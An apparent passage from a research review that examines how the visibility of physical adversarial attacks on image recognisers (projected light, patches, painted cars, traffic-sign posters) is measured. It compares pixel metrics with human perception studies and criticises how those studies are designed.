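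The curve still depends on an average over the whole photograph. CAPAA concentrates its light on the parts of the picture that most affect the classifiers. At threshold 5, this lowered the average colour difference from 4.66 to 3.83, with almost no change in success. Some of that reduction probably came from altering the background less. The object could look just as altered as before, so researchers should also report the colour difference within the object's outline.

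*ProjAttacker* (2025), a projector study on face recognition, uses an evaluation called hiPAA instead of these measures. hiPAA covers an attack's effectiveness and robustness as well as its stealthiness, and its results can't be converted into a colour difference or a PSNR.

An attack that has to work from more viewpoints also tends to need a larger change. In three further scenes, *VIPA* varied how many viewpoints the pattern was designed for. Designing for 18 viewpoints instead of one raised untargeted success from 51% to 91%, but it also raised the average colour difference from 1.45 to about 1.62 and the root-mean-square error by about a fifth. Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency with printed patterns on objects.

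These tests cover a narrow range of distances. In the envelope scene, every test camera was between 0.63 and 0.75 metres away. The object also had to stay still, because a slight movement could misalign the pattern and force the researchers to start again. The results are therefore weak evidence of how large or visible the pattern would be from across a street.

### The projector's own light

All four projector attacks use a reference photograph taken with the projector already on. For SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA, this photograph shows the scene under plain grey projected light. Huang and Ling did this because photographs of dim scenes can be very noisy. Gnanasambandam and colleagues point out that a projector always adds some uniform light, and that this rarely affects a classifier.

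This is a sensible reference for testing a classifier, because it separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of extra light. But a passer-by may well notice the change in light when the projector is switched on, and none of the reported measures includes that change.

In the earlier example of a pale surface in a dim room, the pixel value is 71 with the projector off, 128 under its uniform light and 142 under the attack pattern. The usual comparison includes only the increase of 14 from uniform light to attack pattern, not the increase of 57 from turning the projector on. The uniform light makes the surface almost four times as bright, and the attack pattern increases that brightness by another 25%.

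A photograph of the object can also leave out other signs of a projector:

- a bright lens, for anyone who looks towards it
- the edge of the lit area on a wall behind the object
- a shadow that appears when someone walks through the light
- the beam itself, if there is fog or dust in the air

If experimenters took one more photograph, with the projector off, they could report both the change from the pattern and the total change from the projector. To observe the other signs, they need a wider view of the scene or observers who can move around in it.

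### Ambient light in lux

The uniform light matters less in a bright place. Researchers can describe ambient light in lux, which measures the visible light falling on each square metre of a surface. Offices often have about 500 lux, an overcast day about 10,000 and direct sunlight up to about 100,000.

Projector makers state total output in lumens, and one lumen spread over one square metre gives one lux. A 3,600-lumen projector, like the one in OPAD's outdoor test, gives at most 900 lux when its picture covers four square metres. If an attack pattern adds 90 lux to part of an object, then, ignoring the projector's uniform light, it increases the light there by 18% in the office but only 0.9% under the overcast sky. People can detect brightness differences of around 1% in good conditions, so the pattern would be easy to see in the office and close to the limit of detection outdoors.

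The camera also receives a weaker relative change in daylight, so the attack may stop working as it becomes harder to see. To show that an attack is covert, its success rate and visibility must be measured under the same lighting. Success in a dim room and an invisible pattern in a bright one are not enough, even if the projector settings are identical.

Huang and Ling name sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of SPAA, but the comparisons of SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA give no light level in lux. Other researchers projected short-lived patterns onto traffic signs and modelled how the pixel colours would change under particular environmental conditions. With such a model, researchers can state the conditions in which an attack should work as well as how often it worked in one room.

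Lux describes the light that reaches the object, so a full measurement would also include luminance, the amount of visible light that the surface sends toward the observer. Researchers would measure luminance with the projector off, under uniform light, and under the attack. These figures would let readers calculate the contrast without knowing the camera's settings.

### Light that cameras and people detect differently

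Colour measures rely on the camera recording roughly what a person at the scene would see, which isn't the case with infrared light. Huang and Ling mention an earlier attack on face recognition that used infrared LEDs to project patterns that people can't see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks most infrared light, but some record enough of it to change the picture.

The usual measures can greatly overstate how visible an infrared attack is. If infrared light leaves a pale purple spot in a photograph, the pixel norms rise and CIEDE2000 gives a large colour difference, although nobody at the scene saw that colour. Lux understates the strength of the light because it is weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye, so even strong infrared light measures close to zero.

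A researcher could measure the infrared power on the surface in watts per square metre and state the light's wavelength. A second photograph through an infrared-blocking filter would be closer to what a passer-by sees. Visibility also depends on where the observer is, because a guard watching the camera's video may notice a spot that is invisible to everyone in the room.

An ordinary colour photograph can instead understate an attack that uses polarised light. Polarisation is the direction in which light waves vibrate, and some specialised cameras record it to find glass or work out an object's shape. In *Fooling Polarization-Based Vision Using Locally Controllable Polarizing Projection*, researchers adapted a commercial projector to control the polarisation of its light at each point. The projected patterns, which the naked eye can't see, fooled vision systems that rely on polarisation.

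An ordinary colour photograph of such a pattern could have a PSNR and SSIM close to those of an unattacked scene, even though the input to the polarisation system had changed substantially. Researchers therefore have to measure the attack's size with the sensor that the model uses, and judge its covertness by what people can see. The same photograph can approximate both for visible light, but not for infrared or polarised light.

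### Brief and triggered attacks

A single photograph also doesn't show how long an attack lasted. Unlike an ordinary sticker, a projected pattern can appear for a moment and then be removed. If a pattern appears for half a second in a one-minute video recorded at 30 frames per second, it is present in 15 of the 1,800 frames. If the average colour difference is 6 in those frames and zero in the rest, the average for the whole minute is only 0.05, although a person might easily notice the flash.

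The success rate is just as ambiguous. If the classifier is wrong in all 15 frames, the success rate is 100% of the frames containing the pattern but only 0.8% of the whole video. Whether 15 wrong frames matter depends on the rest of the system, which may ignore a label until it has appeared in several frames in a row. A useful result would include the peak colour difference, the duration, and the number of wrong frames during and after the projection.

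Cameras and people also respond differently to very fast changes in light. For flashes shorter than about a tenth of a second, visibility depends roughly on brightness multiplied by duration. The eye also blends rapidly alternating colours into one steady colour, but a camera with a short exposure can catch one colour before it changes. Huang and Ling mention an attack on face recognition that used this difference to put a pattern in the camera's picture that people did not see.

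A single frame of such an attack could have a large CIEDE2000 difference even when the average of many frames had almost none. The model received the single frame, while a person saw something closer to the average. Interpreting either measurement requires knowing the exposure time and how fast the light changed.

Researchers have also designed printed patches that have little effect until a laser or a sound disturbs the camera. The trigger doesn't change the patch's area, colours or contrast, so measurements of the print are the same whether the trigger is on or off. Experimenters therefore need to compare the attack's success rate with the trigger on and off, keeping the patch in place. They also need to test separately whether people notice the trigger, since a person who sees nothing odd about the patch may still notice a laser spot or hear the sound.

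## Experiments in which people look for altered images

Testing whether people notice an attack requires human observers, because cameras and light meters can record only how much it changes a scene. Researchers have asked people to label altered pictures, strengthen a change until they can see it, rate how bad the change looks, and pick out altered pictures from ordinary ones.

### Labelling altered pictures

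*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested whether a small norm guarantees that two pictures look alike. The researchers asked 399 people in the United States to label 25 small pictures each, choosing from ten options. One group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw pictures altered by ordinary attacks, which only had to fool a classifier. A third group saw pictures with changes of about the same norm that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well. The table shows how often each group chose the correct label.

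| Norm | Size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 test, a member of the team manually edited handwritten digits from MNIST. A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, while changing the same number of scattered pixels leaves it readable. People who saw the edited digits were almost always wrong but nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47). In the other two tests, which used CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers held the norm fixed while raising SSIM for the ordinary attacks and lowering it for the misleading ones.

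The changes to the photographs were large by current standards. An L2 norm of 6 is twelve times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool anyone.

Asking people to label an image is also a poor test of whether an attack is covert, because they can correctly name a stop sign even when they notice the sticker on it. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that whether an attack is inconspicuous is a separate question.

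### Strengthening a change until it shows

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested more directly when people notice a change. They recruited 68 people online and kept the results from the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each person started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, strengthened a change step by step with the arrow keys, and stopped when the picture first looked different. Participants did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph.

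If a norm measured visibility, every just-noticeable version of a photograph would have the same norm. Eight of the ten changes moved a chosen set of s values by the same amount a, so their norm was

‖δ‖p = a × s^(1/p)

Two changes with the same s should therefore become noticeable at the same a for any p. In the cat photograph, one change affected 288 red values scattered at random, and another affected the same number around the eyes. The median a at which people noticed the change was 62 for the scattered values and 37 for the eyes. No value of p accounts for this gap. L0 fails because it does not measure strength, and people noticed a change only once it was strong enough.

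Other comparisons show what the norms leave out:

- **Colour:** in the panda photograph, people noticed a change to all three colours of 96 pixels at a median of 31. For a change to only the red values of 288 pixels, the median was 57.5.
- **Edges:** people noticed a change to a square in the middle of the panda photograph at a median of 6. When the change covered the whole picture, which had almost nine times as many values, the median was 9.5. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.
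- **Very small areas:** many people never noticed a change to a single red value, even when it moved by half the full range.

The edge of a projected pattern might give it away in a similar way, although this experiment did not include projected light.

SSIM also failed the test, as did distances based on a classifier's features and the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution of pixel values must shift to match another. The norm with p = 3 varied least across the just-noticeable pictures, but still varied considerably. The experiment is strong evidence against using one norm for every kind of change, but it used only three photographs, so it is weak evidence that p = 3 is generally the best choice.

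### Where the L2 norm works well

L2 did much better in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people compared 360 attacked pictures with the originals and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the pictures matched the ranking from people's ratings.

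| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring what people see. Their results support this for L-infinity but not for L2, which did better than SSIM and exactly as well as PSNR. The tie with PSNR was inevitable for pictures of the same size.

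Fezza and colleagues' results conflict with those of Sen and colleagues mostly because the tasks differed. Fezza and colleagues used six attacks that all add noise-like changes, at strengths from invisible to glaring, so a measure could do well by ranking weak noise below strong noise. Sen and colleagues compared changes with different shapes, colours and positions. L2 can therefore be a reasonable guide to how visible similar kinds of noise are when viewers can also see the original, but a poor way to compare noise with a patch.

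Two smaller findings fit this explanation. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) collected 39,680 ratings of face pictures from 775 people and found that changes concentrated in small areas looked worse than their average pixel error suggested. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) asked 20 people to pick the five altered pictures closest to an original. The choices were consistent from person to person but could differ from the five closest under the L1 norm, so disagreement between observers is probably not the main reason that norms fail.

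### Twenty attacks and three kinds of observer

In all these experiments except the labelling test, people had seen the original. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, tested people who hadn't. They recreated 20 attacks, ten on untampered models and ten backdoor attacks, in 23 settings on six image collections. They scored the altered pictures with 24 computed measures and collected 1,526 questionnaire responses, containing about 30,000 judgements, from computer science students at three institutions.

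The questionnaires came in three versions, each with 20 pictures or pairs:

- **With the original:** people saw two pictures side by side and said whether they looked identical.
- **With similar images:** people saw three ordinary pictures from the same collection, then judged whether each test picture was benign or suspicious.
- **With neither:** people made the same judgement without any reference pictures.

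The table shows how often people flagged altered pictures.

| Attack | With the original | With similar images | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | About 90% |
| Changes to the whole picture, such as filters and warping | 72.9% | About 50% | 53.7% |
| Instagram colour filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |

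Patches were the easiest to spot, although they covered only about 6% of the picture on average. This is direct evidence against assuming that a small alteration is hard to notice. But these were digital backdoor triggers, mostly in tiny pictures that the researchers enlarged for display. The smallest patches were harder to spot in the larger ImageNet photographs.

People easily noticed the colour filter when the original was beside it, but usually took the filtered image for an ordinary one when it wasn't. The filter changes every pixel, and its average PSNR of 12.6 was the lowest of any attack in the study. A large measured change can therefore go unnoticed if the result looks like a normal photograph and nobody has the original. Some projected light may also go unnoticed by people who arrive after the projector is switched on, because they haven't seen the scene without it, though a patterned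 projection could still look stranger than a uniform filter.

Noise attacks on untampered models were harder to spot than patches, but people still flagged them 62.0% of the time when shown the original and 49.4% when shown similar images. Attacks that needed a pixel budget used 8/255, which Liu and colleagues conclude is too large to go unnoticed. Noise was easier to see on plain backgrounds than in detailed photographs.

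### Correcting for false alarms

Detection rates also depend on how suspicious people are, since someone who flags every picture will catch every attack. Liu and colleagues therefore included unaltered pictures. People flagged 5.2% of these when shown the original for comparison, 12.5% when shown similar images and 23.7% when shown neither.

Psychologists often separate accuracy from suspicion with the sensitivity index, d-prime:

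d′ = z(share of altered pictures flagged) − z(share of unaltered pictures flagged)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d-prime of 0 means people flag altered and unaltered pictures equally often, and higher values mean people tell the two apart better.

| Observer | z for altered pictures | z for unaltered pictures | d-prime |
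|---|---|---|---|
| With the original | 0.70 | −1.62 | 2.3 |
| With similar images | 0.31 | −1.15 | 1.5 |
| With neither | 0.47 | −0.72 | 1.2 |

People without references were therefore the worst at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones. They caught more attacks than people with similar images because they flagged more pictures of both kinds. Liu and colleagues report the extra false alarms but still reject the idea that attacks are likely to go unnoticed by people unfamiliar with the images. The corrected figures don't support that conclusion.

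The slight warping shows this most clearly. Removing the similar images raised its detection rate from 17.8% to 32.6%, but d-prime stayed between 0.2 and 0.3. For the colour filter, d-prime fell from about 3.8 beside the original to between 0.3 and 0.4 with neither reference.

This is a rough calculation from averages over many attacks, image collections and people. The question also changed between versions, from whether two pictures were identical to whether a single picture was suspicious. The formula suits single pictures better than pairs.

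False alarms also varied widely between image collections. With no references, people flagged 48.8% of unaltered pictures in MNIST-M, which shows digits on coloured textures. For ImageNet, the rate stayed below 5.5% in all three versions. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from small, odd-looking test pictures, and the loss could be smaller for ordinary photographs.

The choice of participants matters too. Liu and colleagues first recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but abandoned that version because the answers were almost random. The workers called about half of the identical pairs different, and about half of the completely different pairs as well. Results from paid online observers are hard to trust without check pairs like these.

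### How well computed measures predict detection

Liu and colleagues also compared the 24 computed measures with the detection rates. The table gives rank correlations across the 23 attack settings. The values for PSNR and SSIM are negative because higher scores mean smaller changes. SAM measures the angle between two sets of pixel values, treated as vectors.

| Measure | With the original | With similar images | With neither |
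|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

All four use the original, and they predict detection best when people can see it too. With only 23 settings, the difference between −0.59 and −0.48 could easily be chance, but the drop from −0.82 is less likely to be. The false-alarm correction would not change these figures if it used one average false-alarm rate for each kind of observer, because the attacks would stay in the same order.

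For noise attacks alone, PSNR still correlated well with how often people spotted the altered images, at −0.80 when they were shown similar images and −0.75 when they were shown neither. The correlations were weak for patches and for changes to the whole picture. This is a problem for measuring physical attacks, because stickers and coloured light are more like those changes than like faint noise.

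### Four attacks with the same budget

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, argue that a realistic attack must survive image compression, escape automatic detection and leave the image looking unaltered to people. They compared their own attack, ECLIPSE, with three existing ones, each meant to make a classifier label photographs of cats as dogs.

In the human test, 127 people rated pictures from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible), without the originals beside them. The last column of the table combines ratings of 0 and 1 ("slightly visible"). The compression column shows how many attacked pictures still fooled the classifier to a similar degree after compression, meaning that its confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

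| Attack | Little loss after compression | Detector score | Rated unaltered or slightly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

All the pictures in the human test had the same L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, but the share that people rated unaltered or slightly visible ranged from 8.9% to 82.3%. This is strong evidence that an L-infinity budget does not determine visibility.

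The table is less useful for judging how each attack performs across all three tests, because the compression and detector tests used a budget of 0.1, twice the budget in the human test. The results therefore don't show that any one set of ECLIPSE pictures would do well on all three.

ECLIPSE also shows a conflict between surviving compression and staying hidden. Smoothing its pattern raised the share of pictures with little loss from 24.0% to 89.3%, but in a direct comparison, more than half of the participants found the smoothed version more visible. Physical attackers may face a similar conflict, because coarse patterns are more likely to survive a printer and a camera.

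People who had not heard of adversarial examples gave higher visibility ratings to every kind of picture, including unaltered ones. Visibility ratings therefore need to be compared with the same people's ratings of unaltered pictures. The researchers recruited volunteers through a student mailing list and social media, and most were probably under 30.

Panebianco and colleagues say that there is no universal measure of how stealthy an attack is to people, and that assessing this reliably requires human observers. They cite Liu and colleagues for this claim, so their statement is not independent evidence. Panebianco and colleagues' own ratings support the claim better, at least for L-infinity.

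### Attacks without a pixel limit

Many physical attacks are not designed to stay within a pixel norm. Their closest digital counterparts are "unrestricted" attacks, which recolour a picture or partly regenerate it. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) invited 599 people and tested six of these attacks with 346 who had passed checks for colour vision, understanding and attention.

Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the other three use image-generating models.

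| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

A small study can miss a difference that exists, so Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test. An attack counted as imperceptible only if the test showed that its mean rating was within 0.2 points of the mean for real photographs. All six attacks failed. Failing doesn't by itself prove that people can see an attack, but even the smallest difference in mean rating was more than five times the 0.2-point limit.

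The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the most visible, and the least visible one rarely worked. Fazlija and colleagues used a classifier hardened against small pixel changes, so the attacks probably had to alter the images more. The same attacks might be harder to see against an ordinary classifier.

Real photographs also got lower ratings when people saw them among pictures from AdvPP or ACA. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign that these attacks were harder to distinguish from real pictures. It also makes mean ratings hard to compare across studies, even if they use the same scale.

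None of the 15 full-reference measures they tested reliably predicted the ratings of individual pictures. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the attacks. This is a harder test than the one in *Hide and Seek*, which compared average scores for whole attacks. Noisy ratings could explain some of the weak results, since successful ACA pictures averaged only about two ratings each. But AdvPP pictures had about ten each, and the correlation was still close to zero.

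Natural Color Fool scored best on some measures, although people found its images the easiest to spot. It had by far the best Fréchet distance, the comparison behind FID. Set size may explain part of this, because the distance tends to be higher for smaller sets. Natural Color Fool produced about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP only about 240.

Fazlija and colleagues also tried replacing the observers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. It rated 95.8% of real photographs as real. For four of the attacks, it rated at least 88.7% of the altered images as modified, but this fell to 61.4% for ACA and 29.5% for AdvPP. The model was a cheap way to find obvious changes, but its ratings were not evidence that an attack was hidden.

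### From a screen to the street

These experiments mostly used digital changes to still pictures on screens, and in most of them people knew they were looking for alterations. Someone walking past a real sign isn't looking for alterations and may never look at the sign, but they could also see it from several angles, watch the light move on it or find the projector. The detection rates in these experiments could therefore be higher or lower than those for a physical attack.

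Attacks were also far more common in the experiments than they would be on a street. Half of the rated photographs in *SCOOTER* were altered, as were about 90% of the pairs in the first version of *Hide and Seek*. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 signs carry an attack, and that people judge them as accurately as the observers without references in *Hide and Seek*. They would flag about 68 attacked signs and 2,346 ordinary ones, so about 3% of the signs they flagged would actually carry an attack. After so many false alarms, people would probably become less suspicious and miss more attacks.

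A passer-by could also notice a sticker on a street sign and remember it but have no reason to report it. To measure how often that happens, researchers would have to ask people what they saw without first mentioning that anything might have been altered.

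## Human ratings of painted and patched objects in a scene

A person can see a sticker on a stop sign without finding it odd, so some researchers ask people whether an object looks natural instead of whether they can see a difference. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, use "semantic-level stealth" for looking realistic and "pixel-level stealth" for closely matching the original. Glasses added to a face, for example, change many pixels but can still look realistic.

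An invisible change to an ordinary object leaves it looking ordinary, so pixel-level stealth usually brings semantic-level stealth with it, but an object can also look natural when the change is visible. Since physical patterns mostly have to be strong enough for a camera to pick up, looking natural is often the best an attacker can hope for. In *TPatch*, for example, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) made a roadside patch resemble an ordinary picture so that drivers would see it without becoming suspicious.

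### Seven versions of a simulated car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, collected human ratings of naturalness because many researchers had claimed, without testing, that their attacks looked natural. Their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset contains 2,688 images of a car from CARLA, a driving simulator. The car is shown clean, with a harmless painting, and with each of five attack patterns. Each of these seven versions appears in 384 views, which combine two backgrounds, two light levels, three distances and 32 camera angles.

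The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. Each person looked at 320 images, for 2.5 seconds each, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each image, the screen went dark and they rated the image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). According to the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* (2023), they had to judge whether the picture was "natural and beautiful", so a car that looked natural but ugly could get a lower rating.

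Each rating in the table is a mean opinion score, the average of the ratings people gave an image. Li and colleagues print the scores under example pictures, but those for the clean car and MeshAdv match the overall averages in their text, so the others are probably overall averages too. The last column shows how often a classifier still recognised the car.

| Version of the car | Mean rating | Classifier accuracy |
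|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.93 | 77.3% |
| Harmless painting | 2.85 | 66.8% |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 | 38.3% |
| UPC | 2.48 | 41.7% |
| AdvCam | 2.44 | 40.8% |
| DAS | 2.30 | 35.9% |
| CAMOU | 2.13 | 41.7% |

MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, scored 1.16 points below the clean car. The harmless painting lowered the rating by almost as much, 1.08 points, so the gap for MeshAdv doesn't show that people can recognise an attack. The ratings measure how odd a car looks, and a car with a large cartoon on it looks odd whether or not the cartoon fools a classifier.

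UPC and the harmless painting used the same ten pictures, including a cat, a flower and a cartoon character, so comparing their scores gives a better idea of how much less natural the attack itself makes the car look. UPC scored 0.37 points lower than the painting, about a quarter of the gap between UPC and the clean car. The painting also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, although it wasn't designed to. Harmless decoration is therefore a useful baseline for both an attack's success and its naturalness.

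### Disagreement between raters

People often disagreed about the same image. Li and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gives an image the same rating and close to 0 when the ratings have little to do with the image. It was only 0.22 for the full set of ratings, and rose to 0.34 after they removed the 9% that fitted worst with the rest. Removing ratings that disagree with the others almost automatically raises agreement, so 0.34 somewhat overstates how much people agreed.

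Averages are more reliable than single ratings. If 0.34 describes single ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of ten, the minimum number per image after cleaning:

10 × 0.34 / (1 + 9 × 0.34) ≈ 0.84

The averages are therefore good enough for comparing images, but they don't reliably predict how a particular passer-by would react. A mean near 3 could come from ten people who all chose 3, or from five who chose 1 and five who chose 5. The second pattern is much riskier for an attacker. PAN includes the spread of ratings for each image, so researchers can report the share of very low ratings along with the mean.

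### Distance, angle and the choice of picture

The same car looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. The camera angle also mattered, but the background made no detectable difference. The choice of view can matter as much as the choice of attack. Li and colleagues found that changing the viewing conditions raised naturalness by up to 34.73%, while the best attack's mean rating was 30% higher than the worst's.

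Some of this effect may not come from the attacks, since a clean car may also look better in daylight. Comparing the attacked car with the clean car in the same view would separate the effect of the attack from that of the lighting.

The view can also reverse a ranking. UPC was rated slightly more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam was rated higher at a distance of 10 metres and from two of the eight directions around the car. A researcher who tested only one view could therefore find either attack more natural, depending on the view chosen, even if both were photographed from the same place.

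Li and colleagues suggest testing each new pattern in ten views, which they chose to preserve the rankings in the full dataset. The views cover five directions at two camera angles, all in daylight and at 5 metres. Both angles are steep, so they suit a drone better than a pedestrian. The steeper one, 90 degrees, is probably straight down, because a classifier failed to recognise even the clean car from there. Fixing the distance is hard to justify because the ranking of UPC and AdvCam changed at 10 metres.

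Ratings also depend on what the pattern depicts. Switching to a picture of a cat, the most natural of those tested, raised the ratings of three attacks by 5% to 8%. In a separate test, 14 people compared pictures by how natural they would look on a car, and most often preferred the cat, the dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. Another 14 judged the pictures alone and preferred the flower, the bird and the cat. Naturalness therefore depends on how well a picture suits the object.

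People rated images as less natural when eye tracking showed that their gaze was more concentrated or stayed longer on the car. An odd pattern may attract the eye, but looking longer may also make a pattern seem odder, so this correlation doesn't show which caused the other. DAS was designed to avoid attracting human attention, but people's gaze did not differ between DAS and the other attacks.

### A network that predicts ratings

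Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them. Their network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), needs no reference image. It turns an image into a list of features, f, and compares this list with five learned lists, z₁ to z₅, one for each rating. The more closely f points in the same direction as one of these lists, the higher the probability of that rating:

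pₗ = exp(cos(f, zₗ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, zⱼ))

The predicted score is the average rating under these probabilities:

score = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

If the probabilities are 10%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5%, for example, the predicted score is 2.65.

Training reduces three errors together: the squared difference between the predicted and actual mean rating, the mismatch between the predicted probabilities and the spread of people's ratings, and the mismatch between the parts of the image that influenced the network and the parts people looked at. Li and colleagues included the third because other networks often relied on irrelevant background details.

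The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual ratings. The 504 real photographs show a toy car with printed patterns stuck to it.

| Test images | DPA | Best other method | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all versions seen in training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Simulated, tested version left out of training | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Real photographs of a toy car | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

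On familiar patterns, DPA was much better than SSIM but only slightly better than the best rival network trained on the same ratings. Most of its advantage over SSIM therefore came from training on the human ratings rather than from the network's design. LPIPS did far worse than either, with a correlation of about 0.1, although it predicts visible differences in digital images well.

The results for new patterns and real photographs matter more, because researchers would mainly use DPA on new attacks. A correlation of 0.43 is too weak for DPA to replace human observers, and a laboratory scene with a toy car is very different from a street.

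Invisibility has proved easier to predict than naturalness. Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected ratings from 60 people for 10,586 pairs of clean and attacked images, and their network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those ratings. This task was much easier than judging whether a painted car looks natural, because the attacks were digital and the network could compare each image with the original.

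### Optimising a pattern for the predictor

Li and colleagues also used DPA to design attacks, by adding its predicted naturalness to the objective that DAS optimizes. Eleven new people then rated the results using the ten-view procedure. With a moderate weight on naturalness, the ratings rose by 19% and the attack became slightly more effective. Little changed with a low weight, and the improvement with a higher weight was borderline statistically significant.

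This is mildly encouraging, because a pattern that merely fooled DPA would not have looked better to people. But the test did not include a worst-case search for a garish pattern that DPA scores as natural. DPA is a neural network, so like LPIPS it may be easy to fool, and Li and colleagues leave making it robust to future work. Until it is robust, patterns optimised for DPA need ratings from people who took no part in its training.

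### Looking natural for the wrong reason

An appearance attack makes a detector report a traffic sign where there isn't one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents one called DiffSign, which uses posters with subjects such as pandas. The researchers asked 121 people whether an image contained a real stop sign and whether the image was "likely to appear in daily life". They avoided asking whether anything looked malicious, because that question could make people suspicious.

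| Image | Saw a real stop sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 90% | Not reported |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| NDD | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| FTE | Not reported | 14% |

NDD with the word "STOP" looked the most ordinary, probably because most people took it for a stop sign. The attack is meant to make the machine see a stop sign where people don't, so this object failed despite ranking first for naturalness. The failure was only visible because people were asked what they saw as well as how natural it looked.

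DiffSign did best among the attacks that people didn't mistake for a sign, but 59% didn't think its images were likely to appear in daily life. The comparison doesn't show how much of their doubt came from the attack, because it didn't include a harmless panda poster. In PAN, harmless decoration accounted for most of the best attack's drop in rating.

The researchers also filmed printed posters outdoors. The stop-sign poster fooled the detector in 85% of frames in sunshine, at about 18,000 lux, and in 48% at night, at about 80 lux. The question about daily life gave one overall figure rather than one for each light level, so the results don't show whether the poster looks more or less ordinary in the conditions where it works best.

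### What drivers mention without a prompt

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, came closer to testing what people notice for themselves. They showed 100 American car owners pictures of a clean stop sign, an attacked one, a clean road and a road with an adversarial patch that looked like dirt, without saying that anyone had altered the pictures. When asked directly, people were clearly less willing to agree that the attacked sign was a stop sign, or that the lane lines on the patched road were clear.

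Each person then watched an 11-second video of a simulated self-driving car and described what had happened. Of the 57 who saw the car overshoot an attacked stop sign, only three mentioned anything wrong with the sign. Most said the car had stopped at the sign. The participants had seen a picture of an attacked sign minutes earlier, so someone who had never seen one might be even less likely to mention it.

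Three of the 57 people mentioned the pattern. That is about 5%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Others may have noticed the pattern and thought it unimportant, and the sign's size and angle in the video may have made it hard to see. Even so, direct questioning produced a much higher rate in *Hide and Seek*, where people had to judge whether each picture was suspicious and flagged about 90% of patches.

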